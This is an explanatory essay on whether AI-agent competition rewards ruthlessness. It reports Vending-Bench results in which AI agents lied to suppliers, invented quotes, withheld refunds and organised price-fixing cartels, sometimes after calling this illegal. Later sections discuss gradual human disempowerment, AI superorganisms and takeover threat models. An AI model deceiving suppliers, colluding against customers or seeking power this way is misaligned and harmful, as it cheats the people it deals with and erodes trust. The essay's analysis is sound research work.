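Vending-Bench 2, a test by the San Francisco company Andon Labs, comes closer to running a real business. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of them hostile. It starts with $500, and its score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. In a competitive version, the Arena, several agents run machines in the same place and can email, trade with and pay each other.

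Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished the test with an average of just over $8,000, compared with just under $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Futurism reported. But its methods were often ruthless. According to Claude World, which notes that the agent's instructions were to do whatever it takes, it told a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from him, although it was also buying from his competitors, and got a 40% discount. It also invented quotes from other suppliers, avoided paying refunds and organised its three competitors into a price-fixing cartel.

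Refusing refunds probably wasn't the main reason for the agent's success. In its own review of the year, the agent wrote that this had saved hundreds of dollars, out of a profit of about $7,500. The 40% discount may have mattered more, although the agent placed only one more order with that supplier.

Later Claude models became less ruthless, then more so. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, published in May 2026, reported that price-fixing was the only one of these practices left in Opus 4.8, and that it was less common than before. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, published in June, found that the next model had returned to several of the old practices. Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a rival distributor had offered a lower price. It also planned to supply a competitor with stock so that it could control his prices.

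In other business simulations by the company, Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of 12 runs. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* reports that Opus 4.8 did so in four of 12. With so few runs, a gap at least this big would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally likely to form cartels.

Some of these models had identified their conduct as wrong or possibly illegal before they went ahead. NeuronFeed quotes Fable 5 calling price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" before it fixed prices under another name. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5, released in July, recognised that fixing prices could break American competition law, but later proposed price floors. It also invented competitors' quotes, and paid its customers a total of $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs.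 A model can evidently do well on its developer's tests and still lie when running a business. TechFeed points out that a few days before these results came out, Anthropic had announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models.

The phrase "even in a simulation" also shows that Fable 5 thought it was in one. People who wouldn't cheat a customer will bluff at poker, and an agent that knows it is playing a game might behave better with real suppliers, or it might behave the same. The instruction to do whatever it takes may have made misconduct more likely too, although a real company could easily give its agent a similar instruction.

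Misconduct was not necessary for success. In Andon Labs's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made more money in the Arena than Opus 4.7, which invented quotes and paid no refunds. GPT-5.5 quoted real prices and gave every customer a refund, but it also joined price cartels. Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models and earned less. Honesty may have reduced its earnings, but Andon Labs suspects that its memory was partly to blame. At its highest setting, the model reasoned so much that it had to summarise its records more than twice as often, and so probably forgot more. It did better at a lower setting, though still not as well as Opus 4.7.

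The Arena also shows how ruthlessness towards rivals can help customers. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, describes a contest between GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Kimi K3, which all bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. Suppose 300 customers each buy one bottle from the cheapest seller. If all three sellers had charged $2.15 and shared the customers equally, each would have earned $65. By undercutting the others, Sol would earn $192 and each customer would save a cent.

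The model that broke the most truces did not finish with the most money. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces over all the runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. TechFeed gives the final balances as about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and the $400 gap between Sol and Opus 5 could easily be luck.

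None of these agents was eliminated, copied or retrained during the tests, so Vending-Bench shows how existing models behave, not what selection would do to them. A company could add selection by copying whichever agent made the most money. On these results, it would have copied Sol, which broke its word less often than Opus 5 but also proposed a cartel and then cheated the other members.

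## Would an economy run by AIs still reward treating people well?

The agents in Andon Labs' tests cheated suppliers and fixed prices, but they still had to stock drinks that customers wanted. Real companies depend on people in more ways. Birch needs shoppers, as well as staff who could go and work for Ames, and the politicians who write its laws need votes. Adam Smith wrote that we get our dinner from the butcher's self-interest, not his benevolence. The essay *The benevolence of the butcher* warns against assuming that self-interest will still provide for us in an economy with human-level AI. So far, factory owners have needed workers, which has given workers bargaining power.

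Suppose there is too little electricity for both homes and data centres. A data centre that earns 60p from each unit will pay up to 60p for it. A family that can afford only 30p will go without, although nobody at the power company wishes it harm. If the family owns shares in data centres, it may be able to pay 60p too. Whether the family gets electricity therefore depends mostly on where its money comes from.

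### Labour and what it is for

In a 2025 talk called *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated three things that usually go together: labour, the values that direct it, and what those values are about. If parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, the parents' love for their children directs it, and the children benefit without working or giving orders.

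Carlsmith thinks that people will eventually be unable to compete with machines at almost any job, including priest and poet, unless something severely limits competition. But human values could still compete. An AI agent might earn money for its owner as skilfully as any rival, then give it to her to spend on whatever she cares about. Carlsmith calls this picture strange and open to many objections, but it shows that people could lose their jobs and still keep control.

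On this view, someone could benefit from an AI economy by owning AIs or by mattering to somebody who does. A person with neither advantage would be in a similar position to the village downstream of the tannery. An owner's values can also be entirely human but unkind, and an owner who would cheat her suppliers herself can tell her AI to do it.

### Losing influence without a rebellion

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their future even if no AI ever tried to seize power. They start from the claim that economies, governments and cultures now serve people fairly well. Some of this is deliberate, since people vote, strike and boycott shops. But they think much of it happens because these systems can't work without people. In the United States, for example, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending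 is about 70% of GDP.

AI would weaken both kinds of influence. A firm that waits for human approval is slower than one that lets its AIs decide, so competition pushes firms to hand over decisions as well as work. Students and employers stop investing in skills they expect machines to acquire, which speeds up the change. In one of the paper's simple projections, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines have taken over every task, so rising wages would be poor evidence against the argument.

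Governments would need people less too. They now rely on citizens to pay taxes, and on soldiers and police officers who might refuse an order. In a January 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, said, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." He thinks Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because free, educated people made those states rich and strong.

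Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison and argues that governments should start taxing AI before they lose their reasons to look after people. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about the last two. Saudi Arabia's government keeps its citizens fairly comfortable without letting them choose who governs. Norway also has a lot of oil, but it was a democracy before it found any, which is some support for acting early.

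Culture would also lose a safeguard against harmful ideologies. An ideology that persuaded farmers to stop growing food used to die out with its followers, but it could last much longer if AIs grew the food and spread the ideology.

These changes could reinforce each other. If people lose their wages, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people then depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Duvenaud expects many people to become full-time activists, because the only way to get richer would be to win a larger payment for their own group. Governments might then try to limit their citizens' power to escape the constant pressure.

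Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get necessities, for example because AIs outbid them for electricity.

Most of this is an incentive effect. The same companies and governments treat people worse because they gain less from treating them well, even if nobody in them becomes more ruthless by nature. But Kulveit and colleagues also claim that decision-makers who resist the pressure will eventually be replaced by those who don't. Evidence from real firms suggests that this kind of selection can be slow. It may be faster among AI companies, but powerful states are few and rarely replace each other.

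*preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the paper's first premise. It questions whether today's institutions serve people well enough for the paper's argument to work, because the argument assumes that people can still correct them. If institutions already serve people badly, AI might be speeding up an old problem.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. In them, societies slide towards disaster with hardly any opposition, although people have often fought over new technology. He thinks the expectation of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives. This makes a smooth decline less likely, but resistance can fail, and Kulveit and colleagues expect it to get harder as states automate surveillance and policing.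 Timing also matters, because a general strike would be a serious threat while people still do half the work but would no longer be one once AIs do all of it.

### Who would own the machines?

The strongest reply is that people own the capital. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if AIs earn no wages, all the income from their work goes to their human owners. Even if they did earn wages, people could keep copying them until competition drove wages down to the cost of running a computer. People could also tax whatever AIs earned. As long as people had most of the money, companies and AIs that made culture would still have to please them.

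But the money would belong to very few people. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025) that full automation would remove the main force that has kept inherited wealth in check. So far, when the rich have accumulated more machines, wages have risen because people were needed to run them. If robots can run the machines, extra capital no longer raises wages. Those who save the most then end up with nearly everything, as in Becker's model of patient and impatient households, but here the others no longer have wages to live on.

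Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has it all. For American incomes it is 0.42, and the highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. For American wealth it is already 0.75, and for shares in public companies it is well over 0.9. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth at all.

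Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that even the owners would keep control. Before the Industrial Revolution, landed aristocrats owned most of the capital and ran the government. Industrialists overtook them within 100 to 200 years, even though industrial growth needed a great deal of capital, which should have favoured the aristocrats. The best returns came from new kinds of business, which aristocrats found hard to judge, and many founders started small and reinvested their own profits. Beren expects independent AIs to build up capital in the same way, because no owner could know enough to capture everything they produce.

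He argues that even a leak of 1% would gradually dilute human ownership. This is correct, but the speed depends heavily on the size of the leak. If people lost 1% of their share each time the economy doubled, they would still own 37% of it after 100 doublings, which is more growth than anyone needs to plan for. If they lost half their share each time, they would own less than 1% after seven doublings. Beren guesses that existing owners today get less than half of the new value.

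Trammell gives a reason to expect less wealth to leak away from the owners of capital. New fortunes now go largely to founders and early employees, but this will stop when the entrepreneurs are AIs that somebody owns. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether AIs can keep what they earn. Beren himself sees little economic reason to build independent AIs instead of obedient ones. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers legal entities for AI agents, called A-corps, and concedes that successful ones would accumulate resources. But it argues that the gains from automation have to go somewhere, and that the remedies for most kinds of disempowerment are political.

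People may also matter less as savers. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) defines "breakaway" as the point at which savings from the income of capital and AI labour can pay for all further automation. Before then, automation depends partly on human workers' savings. Afterwards it could continue even if workers saved nothing, although the owners of the capital might still be human.

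Ownership can also be a weak form of control. Beren notes that managers already know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and the gap would widen if the managers were AIs working too fast for shareholders to follow. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* counters that the few people who run the leading states and companies could ask honest AI advisers whether they were losing control. They would have every reason to cooperate to prevent it, and would be few enough to reach a deal. The paper therefore estimates that a future in which everyone loses power, even though AIs do what their owners want, is only about a tenth as likely as one in which a small group holds extreme power or disobedient AIs cause a catastrophe.

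Duvenaud agrees that good advice from AIs is the best reason for hope, but he gives two reasons why it may not be enough. People can all see a disaster coming and still fail to stop it, as they did before the First World War. And governments may not let citizens have AIs that are fully loyal to their users, since such an AI could help organise a protest or a coup.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also tries to make the best case for the other side. In its scenario, there are about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and AIs that sometimes pursue worthless aims of their own give their users an advantage. Some people refuse to use them and slowly lose ground. Others use them and adopt beliefs that make them feel better about it, such as that an AI's wishes are as good as anyone's. Cautious people would control less and less, though nobody had taken anything from them by force.

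The ownership reply is a convincing answer to the claim that everybody would lose influence, but it barely applies to people who own nothing. They would depend on taxes, which need political support, and on the generosity of people who no longer needed them.

### Copies that sacrifice themselves

Some of the conditions that make cooperation worthwhile may be much easier for AIs to meet than for people. Copying is the most unusual condition. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers emulations, programs that imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's job. His talk that year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, applied the argument to AI software in general.

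Suppose an emulated engineer does ten units of work in her best hour but averages four an hour over a whole day, because she gets tired and sleeps. She does 96 units in 24 hours. If her employer saves her at her best, runs a fresh copy every hour and deletes the old one, the copies do 240 units on the same computer. The employer could also teach a thousand copies in different ways, keep the one that learned the most and delete the others.

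This works only if the copies accept deletion. An engineer would try to escape unless she cared more about the group's aims than about her own survival. Shulman calls a group of copies with those priorities a superorganism, after colonies of ants and bees in which individuals die for the nest.

He thinks some people already have suitable attitudes. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys his body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought he dies. Someone with the first view may regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts death for her country, particularly if another copy could take over their plans.

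Copies in a superorganism would also be unusually trustworthy. An employer could test one with staged temptations, study how its software responds, and then run thousands more from the same saved file. The copies would agree to be deleted before their values had time to drift, whereas a person who passes a test of character may change later.

In a competitive market, such groups could take over quickly. Employers would keep adding emulations until wages barely covered the cost of the computers. Suppose an ordinary emulation earns £10 a day and the computer it runs on costs £10 a day. If members of a superorganism do two and a half times as much work, they can pay up to £25 a day for the same computer, and the ordinary emulation can no longer afford it.

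This is selection between groups, as with the firms Hale and Shaw, but without the force that made helpers less common inside each firm. In a superorganism, every copy starts out the same and disappears before it changes much, so selection has almost no variation to act on within the group. Competition could therefore produce far more self-sacrifice than we see among people.

A superorganism could still be ruthless to outsiders. Shulman imagines a surprise attack in which the attacker destroys its enemy completely but loses 90% of its own population. That would horrify people who cared about their own lives, but a superorganism might treat the losses as normal turnover, because it could replace its members as soon as it had new hardware.

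### What hard competition does to workers

The economist Robin Hanson described an economy of emulations in *The Age of Em* (2016). He expected most of them to be copies of a few hundred people, because employers would repeatedly copy the best workers. Wages would fall close to the cost of staying alive, and most emulations would work for most of their waking hours. Many would exist for only a few hours to do a single task, then end or retire to a slower, cheaper computer.

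Hanson thought that this would favour people who were able, conscientious and devoted to their work, rather like today's workaholics. He also expected a partial return to the values of farming societies, such as duty, self-control and religion. He doubted that copying would unite minds on the scale Shulman describes, because nations usually find it much harder than small teams to share values.

Hanson's workers are not especially ruthless. An employee who steals or lies to his boss costs money, so employers would stop copying him. But they would have no such reason to drop a loyal worker willing to cheat the company's suppliers. Hard competition for jobs favours workers who are useful to their employer, so its effect on everyone else depends on the employer.

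### Trust among AIs

AIs might also be able to check each other's honesty by reading each other's code. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit a program with the rule "cooperate if your code is the same as mine, and otherwise cheat". If the miller and the baker both submit this program, each gains 3. If one of them submits a different program, the other's program cheats him and he gains at most 1, so they can trust each other even if they will never meet again.

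In Frank's model, if the cost of inspection fell from 1 to 0.1, the stable share of honest people would rise from 75% to 97.5%. But nobody can yet read an AI model's motives from the billions of numbers it consists of. Two agents could confirm that they run on the same model without understanding it, but they would also need to compare their instructions. Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic agents all ran on one model, and different prompts alone made some careful and others careless.

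Inspection also finds only what the inspector is looking for. A purchasing agent would check whether a supplier's AI was going to cheat it, but might not check whether that AI poisoned a river. Inspection would protect people if they, or AIs working for them, had the right to inspect those AIs and could act on what they found.

Binding promises raise a similar problem. Shulman suggests that two rival superorganisms could enforce a treaty with joint inspection teams made up of copies from both sides. The inspectors would send only short public messages, so they couldn't hide codes in them, and would regularly be reset to an earlier saved state to erase any secrets they had learned. This might prevent a war that would kill people as well as AIs. But the same methods could hold a cartel together. If GPT-5.6 Sol had been able to bind itself to the minimum price it proposed in the Arena, it couldn't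 have betrayed the other sellers by undercutting that price, and customers would have paid more. A player who can't back down can also make extortion work, as the miller did when he refused to change his strategy.

Reputation could matter more among AIs than among people, because copies of a model share one reputation. If one model runs a million shops and cheats customers in one of them, customers may stop using the rest. But a company can rename the model in seconds, so a bad reputation will last only if the agent has a permanent identity. Even a lasting reputation for cheating people won't hurt an AI's business if its main customers are other AIs that will trade with it anyway.

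Leaving a bad partner should be easy for AIs too. A purchasing agent could compare thousands of suppliers and switch immediately. That would discourage cheating if potential partners could see a cheat's record, but otherwise the cheat could find a new victim just as quickly. People could benefit from the same freedom while they had money to spend and companies competed for it. Someone who lived entirely on a government payment could still switch grocers, but couldn't switch away from the government that paid them.

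All these conditions help agents that have something to offer each other. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, expects powerful agents to keep returning favours, perhaps more often, because cooperation makes them more successful, but he is unsure whether compassion for the powerless would survive. If AIs were honest and generous towards each other in an experiment, we would therefore learn little about how they would treat people who had nothing to trade.

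In *The Age of Em*, Hanson suggested one way cooperation among AIs might protect people. People stop working and live on their investments, and emulations hesitate to seize these because the same property laws keep the peace among emulations. This is more plausible if people and AIs hold shares in the same companies and use the same courts, so that robbing one group would alarm the other. But a society can keep its promises to members and still rob outsiders, as Europe's trading nations often did overseas.

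## Would abundance end the pressure to be ruthless?

People with nothing to trade would depend on the generosity of those who own the AI economy, and owners would find it easier to be generous if giving cost them little. If machines made goods so cheap that nobody had to compete for a decent life, known as post-scarcity, owners might have no reason to be ruthless.

The economist John Maynard Keynes made the classic case that abundance could end the pressure to be ruthless in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He predicted that within a century people in the leading countries would be four to eight times as well off, and that the struggle for subsistence would be over or nearly so if there were no important wars and no important increase in population. People would then stop admiring greed and see the love of money for its own sake as "a somewhat disgusting morbidity".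 They could also drop the unjust customs they had kept because these helped to build up capital. But he thought they would have to go on pretending that foul was fair for at least another hundred years, because "foul is useful and fair is not".

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what life would be like if people developed superintelligence safely, governed it well and shared in enormous wealth. He told Big Think that a big windfall generally makes it easier to be generous, but when there isn't enough for everybody, the only question is who will starve. Shleifer's factory owner is an example of such generosity, since she hires adults once she is rich enough.

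Prosperity also gives people more to steal. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, quotes Ben Garfinkel's argument that this matters less than people's growing satisfaction with what they have. Suppose each doubling of a man's wealth adds the same amount to his satisfaction. A man with £10,000 and a man with £10 million would then gain equal satisfaction from taking all the money of a neighbour as rich as themselves. But the richer man has a better life to lose if his neighbour shoots him, so he should be more willing to settle. Assadi points out that this depends on how quickly extra wealth becomes less satisfying, which is a fact about human psychology today and may not hold for whoever makes decisions in future.

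### Need, rank and growth

Suppose Birch's owner pays suppliers late because he might otherwise lose his house. If everyone had a comfortable income for life, he could stop. But he might also pay late because he wants to own the biggest grocer in Britain, and only one person can do that, however rich everyone becomes. Keynes thought that people could satisfy their absolute needs, but that their desire to be superior to others might be insatiable, because the standard rises as everyone gets richer. Incomes in Britain and the United States have since risen by about as much as he predicted, and people still compete hard for rank.

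Even if abundance ended both need and rivalry, selection could continue, because it needs only an inherited difference in growth rates, as with Lewontin's well-fed bacteria. Suppose everybody has plenty and nobody cares about rank. In 1% of families, couples have three children each in every generation, while all other couples have two. After 12 generations, or about 360 years, the larger families make up 57% of the population, although nobody has gone hungry or lost anything to them.

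Parents of three may be kinder than parents of two, so selection for larger families need not favour ruthlessness. Abundance would favour ruthless people only if ruthlessness helped them multiply faster, or helped the firms and programs they own grow faster. Paying late could still help Birch grow faster, even if the owners of both grocers were already rich.

Some of the people Keynes disliked would be well placed to grow richer. He described a "purposive" man who always puts off enjoyment, and who does not love his cat, only his cat's kittens, and really only the kittens' kittens. Keynes expected such people to keep pursuing wealth after everyone else had stopped admiring them for it. But in Becker's model, the household most willing to wait ends up with all the capital, whether or not others admire it. Keynes calculated that the £40,000 Elizabeth I invested from Francis Drake's plunder,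 growing at 3¼% a year, roughly matched Britain's £4 billion of foreign investments in 1930. An heir who spent the whole return every year would still have had £40,000.

### How a surplus runs out

Keynes assumed that population would not grow much, but the main objection to lasting abundance is that it might. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population grows exponentially while the resources that support it grow only by steady additions. As *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* explains, population then soon reaches the limit of resources, and poverty stops further growth. Gregory Clark's *The Logic of the Malthusian Economy* holds that nearly all human societies lived this way until about 1800. Births had to equal deaths in the long run, as they do among animals.

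Jones (2022), in *Discussion of Ian Morris, “Prosperity in the Very Long Run”*, puts the argument into a short formula. If the amount of land is fixed, income per person is

y = A^σ / L^(1 − α)

Here A is the stock of ideas, L is the number of people, σ measures how much new ideas raise output, and α measures how much extra workers raise it. New ideas make everyone richer until population growth makes them poorer again.

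Suppose each person has a thousand times what they need to live, there are no new ideas, and extra people add nothing to output, so α is zero. Every doubling of the population then halves income per person, and about ten doublings use up the surplus. If extra people add something to output, the surplus lasts longer. With α at one half, income per person halves only when the population quadruples, so using up the surplus takes about 20 doublings.

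A human population that doubled every century would take 1,000 years to double ten times, while a population of AI programs that doubled every month would take ten months, if its owners could provide enough computers. Growth in the number of AI programs could therefore use up a large surplus much sooner than human population growth would.

Hanson made the argument for humans and their descendants in a 2009 essay, *Future Fertility*. He assumed that enough people remain free to choose how many children to have, and that children tend to inherit their parents' preferences about family size, through genes or culture. Over a thousand to a million years, a substantial part of the population should then come to want enough children to double its numbers at least every century. Hanson also argued that the economy cannot keep doubling that fast forever. Once its growth slows, income per person falls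 until people can't afford more children.

If the economy took 200 years to double and the population took 100, income per person would halve every 200 years, and a thousandfold surplus would last about 2,000 years. Expansion into space would only postpone the problem. As a reader pointed out on Econlib, the volume within reach can grow no faster than the cube of time. Suppose settlers spread in all directions at a constant speed while their numbers double every century. Between year 100 and year 1000, their volume grows 1,000-fold and their population 512-fold, so the volume per person nearly doubles. By year 2000, it has fallen to about a sixty-fifth of what it was in year 100.

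This could happen even if nobody wanted it. Assadi's example is the spread of farming. Farming produced more food per acre than hunting and gathering, which supported more people, and farmers' greater numbers helped them take land from hunter-gatherers. But early farmers were less well nourished and had more diseases. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition produces even though almost no one would have chosen it.

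Poverty would also make generosity more dangerous. Suppose an AI agent costs £10 a day to run and gives up 1% of its income to treat its suppliers well. An agent earning £10,000 a day would grow slightly more slowly than a less generous rival, but one earning £10.05 could no longer cover its running costs. The poorer agent could still afford kindness that brought in enough repeat business to cover its cost, but not kindness to people who could offer nothing in return.

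### Hanson's dream time

Hanson called the present "the dream time" in another 2009 essay. In *Dreamtime Drift*, written for that essay's fifteenth anniversary, he recalls his view that our distant ancestors lived closer to subsistence than we do and that our distant descendants will too. Wealth now cushions people's mistakes, so they can live long and happily while holding false beliefs or values that don't help them have descendants. In a passage quoted in First Things' *The Delusional Future of Free Association*, he imagines those descendants shaking their heads at how few children we had and how much we spent on advertised products instead.

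On this view, modern decency could be a luxury that greater wealth made possible. A firm that pays its suppliers promptly, at some cost, may last for decades because it has money to spare, and we may wrongly conclude that such firms are not at a competitive disadvantage. Assadi similarly suggests that modern prosperity may be a brief interlude between two Malthusian ages, if people can get only limited wealth from a fixed stock of resources.

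He gives another reason why competition may look weaker now than it will later. Technology changes so quickly that selection rarely has time to finish. People say generals always fight the last war, which is a fair criticism only because each war differs so much from the one before. By the time selection has made armies that are best at one kind of fighting more common, armies need to be good at another kind.

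Suppose again that the two grocers start level and that Birch grows 5% a year and Ames 3%. If a new technology reverses the advantage after 20 years, Birch's share of their combined trade peaks at 59% and then falls. If technology stops changing, Birch keeps gaining and its share reaches 99% after about 239 years.

This protection has two weaknesses. First, new technology makes particular methods obsolete, but some dispositions may be useful with any technology, such as a willingness to reinvest everything or to cheat people who can't retaliate. Selection could keep favouring those dispositions while warehouses and weapons changed. Second, the protection depends on how fast technology changes relative to selection. If AI agents had the grocers' growth rates per week instead of per year, the faster-growing type would go from half the population to nine tenths in a little over two years. AI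 agents might therefore lose this protection even if technology never slowed down.

### What could preserve abundance

People have predicted Malthusian poverty many times since 1798, and so far they have mostly been wrong about the modern world. The economist Bryan Caplan, replying to Hanson on Econlib (2009), agreed that population growth must eventually reduce incomes. But he pointed out that "it has to stop sometime" was just as true when there were 10,000 people, and that population and income per person have since risen together. Keynes's condition of no important increase in population was far from met, but incomes still rose as the world's population grew from about two billion in 1930 to over eight billion now.

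Growth might also never reach a limit. *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a 2009 list of ways to escape Hanson's conclusion, includes this possibility because we don't fully understand physics or what people will value. Hanson answered that he could not rule it out, but that today's physics is our best guide to the limits.

Falling birth rates are the best evidence that abundance can last among humans. According to *Occasional Paper* (2024), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, the United Nations expects world population to rise by about 27%, from 8.2 billion to a peak of about 10.4 billion around 2080. In 2019 it expected the peak to be higher, at 10.9 billion, and to come nearly 20 years later than that.

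This will last only if large families do not produce enough children who want large families themselves. Hanson points to groups such as the Hutterites and Mormons, who have more children than their neighbours and are slowly becoming a larger share of the population. But some of those children leave. If couples have six children each and half of the children leave, the group still grows by half every generation, but if two thirds leave, it stays the same size. If the wish for children is strongly heritable, birth rates should eventually recover in the countries where they fell first. Those countries show little sign of this yet, although selection may need more than the few generations it has had.

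Human birth rates are also a poor guide to how fast software would multiply. Copying a program requires no pregnancy or childhood, and the decision may be made by an owner who wants more workers. Governments or owners could limit copying, but the limit would have to last and cover nearly everyone. If one program in a million escaped the limit and its copies doubled in number every month, there would be as many of them as of all the other programs after 20 months, unless someone denied them computers to run on.

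Bostrom accepts that population has to be controlled. Daniel S. Smith, blogging for the Times of Israel, reports Bostrom's view that countries would have to limit population together because land is finite. Smith also quotes an earlier essay in which Bostrom said that even rapid settlement of space could not keep up with emulated people who reproduced freely. A review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) on the blog Bayesian Investor complains that the book raises Malthus's problem without enough analysis for readers to judge whether there is a good answer.

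Secure property could protect people who have few children even if everyone else multiplies. Caplan suggested that they put the money they save into a trust holding land and other assets that gain value as population grows. Suppose 1,000 people out of 100,000 own 1% of all the land, and keep both their land and their numbers steady while everyone else's numbers double ten times. The group falls from 1% of the population to 0.001%, but each member still has as much land as before, which is now 1,024 times as much as the average outsider has.

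Caplan added that "subsistence" might not be as grim as it sounds. People might be able to afford only two children each, because children had become expensive, and still have wonderful art and entertainment. Anyone willing to have one child fewer could live in luxury. This is some comfort for humans, but less for an AI worker if it can barely afford its own computer.

The trust works only if the majority respects it. One of Caplan's readers objected that once poorer families vastly outnumbered the heirs, they would judge the heirs' wealth unfair and redistribute it, even in a peaceful democracy. The heirs would need courts and governments that kept protecting them after they had lost nearly all their voting power. If AIs enforced the law, the heirs would need the same protection from the AIs.

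Owners could also choose not to expand. *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* suggests that limiting its population might even make a country stronger, because it could spend the money on machines instead of raising people. Hanson rejected the argument. He accepted that countries with strong defences might limit their populations and stay rich, but he did not accept that this would keep the typical person in the world rich, since other countries could still fill up with poor people.

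A country that stopped growing would also need to be able to defend itself against ever richer neighbours. Assadi lists three things that could let people ignore competition: a world government, close cooperation between states, and a strong advantage for defenders. Suppose the country can hold off a neighbour up to ten times as rich. If the two start equally rich and the neighbour grows 2% a year, the country is safe for about 116 years. A limit on total wealth, which Malthus's argument depends on, could help here, because the neighbour might reach that limit before it was rich enough to attack.

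## Do altruistic values lose to selfish ones in the long run?

A country that limits its growth to stay rich may eventually lose to a neighbour that only wants to get bigger. Some writers fear that kindness, pleasure and art will lose in the same way. These things use time or money that could have gone into growth, so agents who do without them might gradually replace everyone else.

### What competition might strip away

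Bostrom described this fear in his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*. He imagined emulated human minds, or uploads, that can alter themselves. People spend much of their lives on things like jokes, music and friendship, and Bostrom suggested that some of these habits may have evolved as ways to show off abilities. Uploads might find more efficient ways to do that. If wages only just cover the cost of the computer an upload runs on, one that spends an hour a day on music earns about 4% too little to keep running, and a copy that works all 24 hours can replace it.

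Consciousness might disappear too. An upload could save money and become more competitive by buying its arithmetic, and later its language or planning, from specialised programs that do these things better. Bostrom worried that this might lead to a very productive economy with nobody conscious left to enjoy it.

Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) describes the same danger in ordinary life, and names it after a god to whom people sacrificed their children. In one of its examples, 1,000 fish farms share a lake. Each earns $1,000 a month, minus $1 for every farm that lets its waste into the water. A filter costs $300 a month and stops one farm's waste. If every farm uses a filter, each earns $700, and if none does, they all earn nothing. But if one farm stops using its filter, it earns $999 while the others earn $699. The others have a reason to copy it, and any farm that refuses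 may go out of business.

Alexander thought several things had kept such traps from ruining everything, including spare resources, the limits of human endurance, and people's ability to coordinate. He expected technology to weaken some of these. For example, an employer who overworks people ends up with exhausted or dead workers, but a machine doesn't need to rest.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, answers that niceness can win if people are about 95% selfish instead of completely so.

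On Alexander's lake, valuing other people's money at 5% of one's own, the figure in *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, would not be enough by itself to make a farm owner buy a filter. The filter would cost him $300 and save each of the 1,000 farms $1, which he would count as a benefit of about $51. But the farmers could vote to make filters compulsory. This would raise each farm's income from nothing to $700, so even a completely selfish farmer should vote for it, and farmers with a little goodwill might help to pay for the inspectors.

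### Altruists who wait

Paul Christiano argued in 2013 that evolution does not favour self-interest as such. Suppose one person wants to fill the universe with happy people, and another wants to fill it with copies of himself. If the first began by making people happy, the second would take all the land. So she will first gather and defend resources, as he does, and use them for happy people later. Anyone who cares about the distant future has the same reason to survive and save, whatever they want that future to contain.

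Christiano gave two reasons why history seems to contradict this. Animals don't plan towards distant goals, so evolution could only give them immediate urges to eat, fight and breed. People do plan, but they can't pass on their values reliably. If a charity keeps 90% of its founder's aims each time its staff turns over, only about 12% will remain after 20 turnovers. An AI that planned centuries ahead and copied its values exactly would have neither problem.

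Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, quotes Christiano's conclusion: "What natural selection selects for is patience." Christiano thought that people today who care what happens in a thousand years would end up with the most influence then, much as the most patient household ends up with all the capital in Becker's model. Since selfish people mostly care about their own lifetimes, he expected the future to be more altruistic than the present. He thought the surviving mixture of values might be ten times worse than his own, judged by his standards, but probably not a thousand times worse.

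In a 2019 essay, Christiano used the name "strategy-stealing assumption" for the related idea that agents with good values can copy any strategy their rivals use to gain resources. Suppose an AI with worthless aims controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the rest. If people form 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and as good at competing, each group should end up with as much as the AI does. People would then keep 99% of the world's resources and could decide later how to use them.

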